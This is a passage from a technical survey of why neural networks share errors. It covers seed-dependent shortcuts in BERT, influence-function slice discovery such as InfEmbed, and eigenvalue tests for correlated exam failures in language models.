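Juneja and colleagues first compared the five networks that did best on the word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Mixing two good networks or two bad ones usually did not raise the loss much, but mixtures of a good and a bad network tended to have much higher loss. If we picture loss as height, the two kinds of network lie in separate basins with a ridge between them.

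The researchers then sorted all the networks into two clusters, measuring the distance between two networks as the largest barrier on any part of the path between them. The clustering used no HANS sentences, yet a network's position relative to the two clusters predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap pairs. Networks in the smaller cluster tended to ignore word order. Those in the larger cluster took grammar into account but were more prone to the constituent shortcut, so the two clusters represent different flawed strategies.

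Cluster membership explains only part of the spread in HANS accuracy, and networks near the boundary of a cluster behave a little like those on the other side. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), calls dividing the networks by HANS accuracy and dividing them by basin "essentially equivalent", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

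Longer training may move some networks out of the worse basin. In an experiment on recognizing duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues found that networks near the boundary could drift towards the better cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster settled further into it. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than ten epochs, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its performance on HANS.

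The barrier depends on all the weights together, so it does not show which weights produce the shortcut. Like covariance across retraining runs, it also cannot reveal a shortcut that all runs share.

### Do the templates create the correlation?

Sentences from one HANS template are near-copies of each other, so the correlation might come from the test set rather than the networks. Zhou and colleagues partly accept this objection. The test sets with the most variance are generally built from templates or other rules, and sets of natural sentences show much less. EQUATE, a test of reasoning about quantities, has both artificial and natural sentences. BERT-base's adjusted spread on the artificial sentences was 13 times its adjusted spread on MNLI, but on the natural ones it was about the same as on MNLI.

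However, nearly identical sentences do not always make scores vary widely between runs. All 100 BERT runs scored between 0% and 4% on the template with passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", even though these sentences are as alike as those in any other template.

Near-copies also cannot explain why scores on different templates rise and fall together. On the five templates that test cases where word overlap fails, the scores had standard deviations of 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points across the 100 runs. The standard deviation of their average would be about 6 points if the scores were uncorrelated and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. McCoy, Min and Linzen measured 12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between templates. The templates use different grammatical constructions, so the runs must differ in something more general than their response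 to one sentence pattern.

Evidence from outside HANS supports this. After training on the extra HANS-like pairs, BERT also did better on another group's test of comparative sentences, which uses different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS. The improvement was large for short sentences and modest for long ones. Juneja and colleagues identified their clusters using loss on ordinary MNLI examples. They found similar clusters among the networks that recognize duplicate questions, where cluster membership predicted accuracy on real questions with their words rearranged.

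The templates therefore magnify a real difference between networks. If pairs like the 5,000 word-overlap examples made up 1% of a varied test set, the 50-point gap between the best and worst runs would make a difference of half a point in the total score.

### Evidence from newer models

Retraining current large models is expensive, so it is unclear whether they would differ between seeds as BERT did. Researchers have instead studied small models, retrained parts of larger ones, or followed a single model during training.

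The clearest splits occur in small networks that learn to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. Only the second is correct English. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained such networks with 50 seeds on several mixtures of data in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). All runs were perfect on sentences like the training examples. On sentences that distinguish the rules, some runs kept switching between them, but every run that settled ended at 0% or 100% accuracy.

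The training data determined how likely each outcome was. When the data contained no clauses embedded in the middle of a sentence, all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained networks with 80 seeds on data in which 90% of the relevant sentences favoured the correct rule. Most of their six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% instead of splitting this way, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently.

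Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of pre-trained language models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, the 80 runs of the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned the required answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model three times as large consistently scored at least 25% with the same mixture, but its runs also split when the share of exam questions was lower. The runs differed in whether they learned the answer format rather than in which of two competing rules they learned, but the effect is similar because one difference in what a run learns determines its results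 on the whole exam.

Other studies find less variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pre-training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outlying runs.

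*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) also reports mostly stable results on grammar tests of models trained with three seeds. The average gap between the best and worst seed was 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this scale compresses differences below the guessing level of 50%, so a gap between 0% and 50% accuracy counts as only 0.07. A difference as large as the one between the BERT runs on HANS could therefore look very small on this scale.

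A study with three seeds can also miss an outcome that occurs in a minority of runs, or catch one by luck. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a model that reasons in Greek. Two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, with drops in both logic and instruction following. The language and length of the reasoning hardly changed. This looks like a failure that affects only some runs, but three runs are too few to establish how common it is.

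A model's accuracy on a test can collapse and recover within a single training run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved versions of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In one test, the model saw arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a problem whose answer was not 4. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The model's scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout training.

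Wen and colleagues then checked whether a saved version that relied on a shallow pattern in one dataset did the same in others. The correlation between datasets was usually low, so most of these lapses were confined to particular kinds of problem. The correlation was higher in larger models.

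## Vine snakes and analog clocks: errors traced to the same training images

A network trained on ImageNet often misclassifies photographs of vine snakes and analog clocks. Wang and colleagues found that these errors belong in one group, because the same training images push the network towards the wrong answer in both cases. The four most harmful images had different labels, but all showed a clock hand, which is long and thin like a vine snake. Someone sorting the errors by subject would have had no reason to group snakes with clocks.

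Unlike the experiments on BERT, this one needed only a single trained network, a ResNet with 18 layers that classified about 70% of the test images correctly. The method can therefore point to a cause that every training run would share. But the evidence is somewhat indirect, because Wang and colleagues kept the search simple by looking for harmful images in the test set and treating them as if the network had trained on them. The training set probably contains similar pictures, since both sets come from the same source, but the network never trained on the four that the paper shows.

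### Estimating the effect of one training image

Removing a training image and retraining the network shows how much that image affected the loss on a test image. Doing this for every image in ImageNet would take more than a million training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from the trained network, without retraining it. Koh and Liang brought the technique from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017.

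The calculation starts with the gradient of the loss on an example, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training examples should sum to zero, because otherwise a further adjustment would lower the average loss. Removing one training example z′ changes the sum, and the weights shift until the remaining gradients sum to zero again.

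How far they shift depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each entry of the average gradient changes as each weight changes. Where the curvature is strong, a small shift restores the balance, and where the loss is nearly flat, it takes a large one. With n training examples, the weights move by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z′), where ∇L(z′) is the gradient for the removed example. Multiplying this shift by the gradient for a test example z gives the approximate change in the test loss. Without the constant 1/n, the influence of z′ on z is

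I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the influence is positive, removing the training example z′ would raise the loss on z. If it is negative, removing z′ would lower the loss, and Wang and colleagues call z′ an opponent.

A model with a single weight illustrates how the influence formula estimates the effect of removing a training example. Suppose the training data are ten numbers with an average of 5, and the loss is the squared distance between the weight and each number, so the best weight is the average. If one of the numbers is 14, removing it lowers the average to exactly 4, and the influence formula predicts 4.1. The estimate is good here because the loss has a simple shape, unlike the loss of a neural network.

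The Hessian is also too large to write out for a real network. Wang and colleagues used only the 8.9 million weights in the last part of the ResNet, but even that Hessian would have about 79 trillion entries. They approximated it with 100 directions in which the loss curves strongly, which can be found without constructing the full Hessian.

### Grouping errors by influence

Comparing two errors by the influence of every training example on each of them involves as many numbers as there are training examples, which is too many to cluster easily. The approximation of the Hessian provides a shorter description. It has the form H⁻¹ ≈ Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where the columns of M are the 100 directions and λ holds the curvature along each. The influence embedding of an example is

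μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

The embedding μ(z) is a list of 100 numbers, and the influence of a training image z′ on a test image z is the dot product μ(z′)·μ(z), the sum of the products of matching entries. If two test images have nearly the same embedding, every training image must have nearly the same influence on both, because the difference in its influence is the dot product of its embedding and the small difference between theirs.

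InfEmbed sorts the embeddings of all the test images into clusters with K-means. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, then repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its images. Since users rarely know how many clusters to ask for, a second version splits the test set into three clusters and keeps splitting each of them. It stops splitting a cluster when the model is inaccurate enough on it for the cluster to count as a slice, or when the cluster is too small to be of interest. To look for the cause of a slice, the researchers add up the embeddings of its images and find the training images whose dot product with the sum is most negative.

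### Why correcting one error changes another

For the last layer of a network, a short formula gives the link between two errors. Let x be the activations that reach this layer. The layer multiplies x by one row of weights per class to get a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities p. Let y be a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss for the row belonging to class c is (p_c − y_c)x. Multiplying the gradients for two images entry by entry and adding up the products gives

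∇L(z)·∇L(z′) = [(y − p)·(y′ − p′)] × (x·x′)

The first factor compares the mistakes, and the second compares how the network represents the images. We can call the result the coupling between the two errors.

In an invented example, the classes are vine snake, analog clock and magnetic compass. The network mistakes a picture of a vine snake for a compass, assigning the three classes probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%, so y − p = (0.8, −0.1, −0.7). It also mistakes a picture of a clock for a compass, with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, so y′ − p′ = (−0.1, 0.8, −0.7). The first factor, (y − p)·(y′ − p′), is −0.08 − 0.08 + 0.49 = 0.33. The coupling is 0.297 if the network represents the two pictures similarly, with x·x′ = 0.9, but only 0.0165 if it represents them very differently, with x·x′ = 0.05.

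Now suppose the network takes one training step on the snake picture, with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss on the clock picture falls by about 0.1 times the coupling, or 0.0297 in the first case and 0.00165 in the second. In the first case, the step changes the clock picture's scores by +0.072 for snake, −0.009 for clock and −0.063 for compass. The score for clock, the correct answer, falls slightly, but the score for compass falls much more, so the probability of clock rises from 20% to 20.6%. The probability of snake also rises, from 10% to 11.2%. The step helps with the clock picture only because the network favored the same wrong class, compass, for both pictures.

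The coupling can also be negative, in which case the training image makes the error worse. In one of the ImageNet slices, the network often mistook sidewinders for the similar-looking horned vipers, and the strongest opponents were pictures of horned vipers. Suppose the network gives a sidewinder a 70% chance of being a horned viper, and gives a horned viper in the training set only a 60% chance. With the sidewinder class first, y − p is (0.7, −0.7) for the sidewinder and (−0.4, 0.4) for the horned viper, and their dot product is −0.56. Training on this horned viper makes the network more likely to misclassify the sidewinder as one too. A horned viper that the network already recognizes with 99% confidence gives a product of only −0.014. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the opponents were hard examples of the other class.

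InfEmbed also uses gradients from earlier layers, and the Hessian gives some directions more weight than others, so the formula covers only part of what the method measures. Strong coupling also doesn't imply that two errors are correlated across retraining runs, since both may occur in every run.

### Snakes, dogs and news articles

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues searched for slices with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy. They found 25 such slices, which total 954 images and have an overall accuracy of 34.9%. The paper's main text gives the test set as 5,000 images, but the appendix gives 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, or 50,000. The larger figure must be right, because with only five images per class, a slice of 25 images could not consist mostly of sidewinders. The slices therefore contain about 620 of the network's roughly 15,000 errors, or 4%.

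The errors in these slices appear to have different kinds of causes. The network mistook both collies and borzois for border collies, a similar-looking breed. It labelled pictures of wedding gowns "groom", and the opponents were pictures labelled "groom" that also showed a gown. Other slices point to faults in the labels rather than the network. Two ImageNet classes are both named "maillot", and some pictures of people in sunglasses are labelled "lipstick" or "bib" because they also contain those things.

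Wang and colleagues also applied the method to AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes: business, science and technology, sports, and world news. A fine-tuned BERT made 475 errors on the 7,600 test articles. Nine slices contained 438 of these errors, and BERT's overall accuracy on them was 3%. In one slice, BERT labelled all 45 business articles "world". They included stories about a British supermarket, the Nigerian Senate's claim against Shell and cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast, so BERT may have relied on the names of countries. Another slice had 139 articles, nearly all with the official label "science and technology", and BERT labelled most of them "business". These articles were about companies such as Google and Intel, so BERT's answer is arguably as good as the official one.

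One objection is that the method partly builds in its own success. The gradient contains y − p, so errors with the same correct label and the same wrong answer tend to end up in the same cluster, whatever caused them. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because earlier methods needed a separate term to achieve it. But on AG News, a simple table of confusions would have done almost as well. Four classes allow only twelve kinds of confusion, and by the paper's figures, the six most common account for about 90% of the errors, compared with 92% for the nine slices. One slice of 20 mostly business articles includes stories that share a label but have no evident subject in common: emergency money for a Texas state agency, a man who lies awake thinking about bank signs, and plans for a casino beside a football stadium.

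The slice of snakes and clocks is more interesting because a confusion matrix would not have grouped two such different classes, and the network's wrong answers in this slice varied. But the idea that clock hands are a shared cause is still a hypothesis. Nobody retrained the network without the pictures of clock hands to see whether it then classified other snakes and clocks correctly.

### Tests with planted faults

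Researchers can test a method more strictly by creating a fault and checking whether the method finds it. Wang and colleagues did this with a network trained to sort hand X-rays into five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the "mid-puberty" group and left the test images unchanged. A network that relies on the added signal should fail on mid-puberty test images, which lack it. With each signal, the slice with the lowest accuracy consisted of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of its 50 strongest opponents were training images that carried the signal.

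That figure could reflect something about the age group other than the signal. Every mid-puberty training image carried the signal, so Wang and colleagues were in effect counting how many opponents belonged to that group. On the other hand, training images usually help test images with the same label, as the formula for the last layer suggests, so the harm these images did is notable. Adding the signal to only half of the group would have separated the two explanations.

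Wang and colleagues also compared InfEmbed with Domino, another method for the same task, called slice discovery. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) created 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a network and at least one known slice. They planted three kinds of fault: a group could be rare in the training data, a property could be misleadingly correlated with the label, or some of the group's training labels could be wrong. Domino describes each image with CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, or with a similar network for medical data. It then groups examples with similar descriptions, labels and predictions, without looking inside the network it examines. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

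The comparison below uses precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical examples that belong to the planted slice.

| Data | Method | Rare group | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
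| | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. This suggests that the network's gradients contain information about its errors that a separate description of the images lacks. But InfEmbed needs access to the weights and the training data, whereas Domino needs only the network's predictions. Both methods' scores may also be too low because, as Eyuboglu and colleagues point out, a trained network can have faults that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them.

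In another benchmark, SpotCheck, the network has to detect squares in artificial images. InfEmbed found 91% of the planted faults, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, which clusters the last layer's activations together with the network's confidence. But InfEmbed's false discovery rate was about twice as high (0.15 compared with 0.07). Wang and colleagues describe the result as an improvement, though that depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false lead.

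Wrong labels can be especially hard to detect. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to use the written reports and technical records that accompany chest X-rays. The baseline was the share of all misclassified images that belonged to the planted group. With images alone, Domino's precision was 0.62 for a rare group, compared with a baseline of 0.30, and 0.57 for a misleading correlation, compared with 0.47. For wrong labels, it was 0.667, no better than the baseline of 0.672. Adding reports and records sometimes helped a great deal. Technical records alone gave a precision of 0.91 for the rare group, but in that test the planted fault concerned the angle of the X-ray, which the records state.

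### From a group of images to a correct explanation

Even a perfect grouping does not identify the cause of the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to look at the opponents and guess which of their properties is responsible. The guess seems easy with clock hands, but it was much harder when they grouped a network's answers on 107 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset. They note that a layperson could not easily see how the three clusters differed, so they looked at the patients' other diagnoses. The clusters of false alarms seemed to differ in which other lung diseases the patients had, but one of these differences, the presence of legionella, is based on a single image.

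*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people correctly guess where a network fails. The researchers trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices, and the researchers added 20 random samples of errors for comparison. Fifteen people with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 of these groups, with up to 20 images per group, and described where the network seemed to fail.

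The researchers then gathered up to 40 images that fitted each description, including images the network got right, and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the network's usual accuracy for that object. Of the 136 descriptions with enough images, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

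How well a description fitted the slice was almost no guide to whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods may be responsible, because they select images that the network got wrong. If the network detects most giraffes behind fences but misses a few, a slice may contain only the misses, and the viewer will conclude that fences are the problem. The three viewers of a slice also often disagreed. They all gave the same description for only 25% of the slices, and gave three different ones for 30%.

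The study did not include InfEmbed, but its result also applies to the clock hands. A striking property shared by four pictures is weak evidence that the property causes the errors. A better test would be to collect new pictures of snakes and other objects that resemble clock hands and see how often the network fails on them.

Language models make it easier to collect such examples. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to find the texts in a dataset that match a short description, such as "Muslim". A developer who suspects that a toxic-comment filter treats comments about Muslims unfairly could then measure its error rate on all the matching comments. A simple keyword search would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

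Another approach builds the explanation into the network. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used networks that first predict a list of named properties, such as a bird's size, and then choose a class from those predictions alone. This let the researchers change one predicted property and see how the answer changed. One of their test sets, Waterbirds, contains land birds and water birds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. The network classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, although researchers generally expect networks to fail when the background doesn't match. It mistook one group of land birds for water birds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", a property that belongs to water birds in about 94% of cases. A lake in the background made the mistake more likely.

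In the slices that best matched the known failures on Waterbirds, at least 70% of the images belonged to the failing groups, compared with 25% or less for the other methods tested on the same networks. The method also does not rely on a separate model to describe each slice. When Konforti and colleagues used two methods that do to explain errors on a group of women's faces, one produced the word "native" and the other "man". However, someone has to list the possible causes in advance, and the method cannot name a cause, such as clock hands, that is not on the list.

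All slice discovery methods also share a limitation: they can find a fault only if it causes errors in the test data. In the bone-age experiment, the errors appeared only because the test images lacked the planted signal. If the researchers had added it to the test images in the same way, the network would probably have scored well, and there would have been no slice to find. Searching the training data instead is of little use, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, because networks usually fit it so closely that few errors remain. Most benchmarks also involve whole-image classification with simple misleading correlations. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds one for tasks in which a network finds or outlines individual objects, where a failure may depend on an object's position relative to others.

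### Influence estimates in language models

InfEmbed is limited by the quality of its influence estimates, and researchers have long disputed how accurate these are in deep networks. *IMU* (2025) summarizes a study by Basu and colleagues, who found that the estimates often failed to predict what happened after retraining. Their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and other design details.

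There are theoretical reasons to expect this. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but researchers usually stop training earlier. The effect of removing a single example is also hard to define in practice because it depends heavily on the randomness of retraining. Jordan's networks disagreed on about 5% of test images after a tiny change to one weight, so comparing two single runs could not isolate the effect of one training image.

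Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested the estimates on whole groups of training sentences. They trained language models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model handled the construction correctly, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed. To focus on the construction, they ranked sentences by how much more each influenced a correct test sentence than an incorrect version of it.

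The construction appeared in up to 86% of the top ten for sentences such as "There are few cars", but in at most 51% for questions and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, and in only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives every time. But many of the top-ten sentences without the construction were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Influence estimates may therefore identify useful evidence outside the researchers' intended category, which makes the estimates hard to score.

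They did worse on facts, such as the capital of a country. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds mentioned only one, and 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step in the calculation that gives extra weight to very short texts. This step could make a group of errors about geography falsely appear to share a cause in the training data.

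The tests used a single seed and models far smaller than current ones. Sindlinger and colleagues report earlier results for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Other research suggests that in larger models, the influential examples resemble the test sentence in more abstract ways. This would make them more useful for finding shared causes but harder for a person to recognize.

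Redundancy in the training data is a particular problem for finding a shared cause. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which also studies how language models learn grammar, notes that influence functions may miss a group of training sentences if only removing the whole group has a measurable effect. ImageNet probably contains hundreds of pictures with clock hands, so removing any one would change little, even if together they cause all the errors on vine snakes.

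To check its influence scores, the same study trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. Even if such a check succeeds, the scores may not predict how large the effect of a removal will be. Training so many models was possible because the model had only 67 million parameters, and would have been too expensive with a much larger one. The study cites evidence that training data tend to affect small and large models in similar ways, so experiments on small models may still indicate which groups of examples are worth investigating in large ones.

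## Exam questions that language models fail together

Influence estimates require the training data, which companies rarely publish for large language models. Exam results are much easier to obtain and offer another way to look for shared causes. A model that never learned how a certain enzyme works should tend to fail every question that depends on that enzyme. So if models fail a group of questions together, the cause might be one missing piece of knowledge.

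Ali tested this hypothesis in a 2026 workshop paper and found little support for it. Most of the joint failures the test detected came from how the exam was run or from a preference for certain answer letters.

### Why repeating the exam does not reveal missing knowledge

A missing fact lowers a model's pass rates but can't make its answers vary together from pass to pass. Suppose two questions depend on the same fact, and a model answers each correctly 90% of the time if it knows the fact and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Over repeated passes, the model that doesn't know the fact gets both right 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the covariance is zero.

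The covariance appears only across several models, when some have learned the fact and others have not. If half have learned it, the average pass rate on each question is 60%. Both answers are right 45% of the time (the average of 81% and 9%), compared with 36% if the results were independent. The covariance is 0.09 and the correlation is 0.375. Finding shared gaps in knowledge therefore requires many models, because repeated answers from one model can reveal only problems with the procedure.

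### An eigenvalue threshold

Ali records the results in a correctness matrix with one column per question and one row per pass through the exam, or one row per model when several models take it. Each entry is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Questions with the same result in every row can't correlate with anything, so Ali leaves them out. For a single model, the test uses only borderline questions, which the model gets right on 5% to 95% of passes.

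The next step is to calculate the correlation between every two columns. With 173 questions there are 14,878 pairs, and over 100 passes chance alone gives each pair a correlation of roughly plus or minus 0.1. A weak but real link would be invisible in any one pair. Eigenvalues make it possible to pool the evidence from all of them. An eigenvector of the correlation matrix assigns a weight to each question, and its eigenvalue measures how much the weighted total varies from row to row. If all questions are independent, every eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix is 1. If n questions all have correlation κ with each other, the largest eigenvalue is

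1 + (n − 1)κ

which is the same expression as the divisor for grouped test questions. It grows with the number of questions, so even a tiny correlation produces a large eigenvalue if enough questions share it.

Chance correlations also spread the measured eigenvalues around 1. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 how far this spread extends in a large table of independent entries. Its upper edge is

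λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²

where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of rows. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had 173 borderline questions over 100 passes, so γ is 1.73 and the threshold is 5.36. An eigenvalue above it suggests that some questions succeed and fail together more often than chance allows. Ten times as many passes would lower the threshold to about 2.0. Because the formula is exact only for very large tables, Ali also compared each result with 1,000 simulated tables of independent answers that had the same pass rates.

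### One model, many passes

Ali carried out twelve runs in which every answer had its own random seed, using five models with up to 8 billion parameters and three tests: MMLU, HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). None of these runs produced an eigenvalue above the threshold. In three further runs, all the questions in a pass shared either a seed or a prompt, and each of these runs produced an eigenvalue above the threshold.

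| Run (100 passes of MMLU) | Borderline questions | Threshold | Largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared prompt | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, independent | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared prompt | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 | 2 |

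The effect of a shared seed comes from how the software picks each word. It draws a random number for every word in the vocabulary, divides each word's probability by its number, and outputs the word with the largest result. Questions with the same seed get the same numbers. If those numbers favour "B" at the step where the model gives its answer, they favour it in every question. On that pass, the model then does well on questions whose correct answer is B and badly on the others.

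Each answer, taken alone, still follows the model's probabilities, so the fault doesn't show in any single question. It doesn't show in the total score either, because gains on some letters cancel losses on others. The number of correct answers varied slightly less between passes than it would if the answers were independent. In the variance identity, the positive and negative covariances cancelled.

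In the shared-prompt runs, five worked examples preceded every question, and each pass used a different set. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters of the examples. Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy them, but its results on two passes were more alike when they shared an example.

The twelve negative results are stronger evidence against a weak influence shared by all borderline questions than against a small cluster of correlated ones. Ali simulated a common influence that gave all 173 of Llama-3-8B's borderline questions a correlation of about 0.025, and the test detected it every time. By the formula above, this correlation raises the largest true eigenvalue to 5.3. Nine questions with a correlation of about 0.1 raise it only to 1.8, and the test detected such a cluster in just 11–12% of simulations, compared with a false alarm rate of 5–8% in simulations without any cluster. A separate check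 found no sign that borderline questions from the same subject were linked.

### Twenty-four models and the letter A

To look for shared gaps in knowledge, Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models from ten families, with between half a billion and 22 billion parameters. Because stronger models do better on nearly everything, the standard of comparison was a set of simulated models that differ only in overall skill. In the basic version, a model with skill θ answers a question correctly with probability

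1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Other versions allow for lucky guesses. The simulations are necessary because a single scale of skill can produce a second large eigenvalue. With answers scored only right or wrong, questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly than questions of different difficulty.

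The largest eigenvalue in the real data reflected skill. The second was 49.9, higher than in at least 99% of simulations of each version that reproduced the first eigenvalue properly. Something besides skill therefore linked the questions. An obvious candidate is a gap in knowledge that only some models had.

But the questions with similar weights in this second pattern tended to have the same correct letter. To separate letter from content, Ali gave every model each question four times, moving the options along by one letter after each round. If a question's correct answer moves from B to C, the question should keep its old weight if the pattern comes from content, but take on the weight of questions whose answer was originally C if it comes from the letter. In the three rearranged versions, the weights correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with those expected from the letter, and only −0.06 to 0.16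 with the questions' original weights.

The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the original questions. It was accurate when the correct answer was A and did worse than random guessing otherwise, so its results in the original order looked like knowledge of one set of questions and not the rest. Rearranging the options intervenes on the input, in the sense used in the earlier definition of a shared cause. Moving the right answer to A corrects many of this model's errors, and moving it away from A turns correct answers into errors, though each question still requires the same knowledge.

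Without Llama-3.2-1B, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, below the 40.1 that could plausibly arise from guessing and differences on a single scale of skill. Removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. The lower-ranked eigenvalues still differed from the simulations, though by less.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements. A model that guesses with fixed letter preferences succeeds with probability equal to the product of its four letter probabilities, which is at most (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. Under this rule the second eigenvalue was unremarkable. The third and fourth were slightly high, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 against two versions of the skill model, but later checks found these only borderline significant. The excess disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of close relatives. The pairs that mattered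 most were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The models in each pair may have the same gaps in knowledge because they had similar training data, but Ali didn't test this.

This is weak evidence against the original hypothesis. In simulations where a second skill affected 125 science and mathematics questions, the test detected it over 90% of the time if it mattered as much as overall skill, but only about a fifth of the time if it mattered half as much. The test would probably not detect a missing fact that affects five or ten questions. Ali also chose several analyses after seeing the data, including removing single models and searching for influential pairs. All 24 models are small by current standards. The letter effect is the best-supported result, because the rearranged questions tested it directly.

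### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Missing knowledge may lower pass rates without linking answers between passes, so it helps to know how much of a model's error recurs when it repeats a task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, a group that included some of the leading reasoning models in mid-2025. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into squared bias, which repeats, and variance, which doesn't.

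The division is easiest to follow on SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result. If a unit test passes in a share p of runs, its average error is 1 − p, which splits into

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A unit test that fails in 24 of 30 runs has an error of 0.8, made up of 0.64 squared bias and 0.16 variance, so variance accounts for 20% of its error. For a test that fails in only 3 runs, the error is 0.1 and variance accounts for 90% of it. Across a collection of equally weighted unit tests, variance's share of the error is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass on a second run. For Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, the equivalent share across retraining runs is about 38%, since a second network repeated 62% of the first one's errors.

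For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a related formula based on probabilities. The varying share rose with reasoning length on all the benchmarks they tested, and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. The blog post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether it does. It criticizes the main comparison, which groups questions by average reasoning length.

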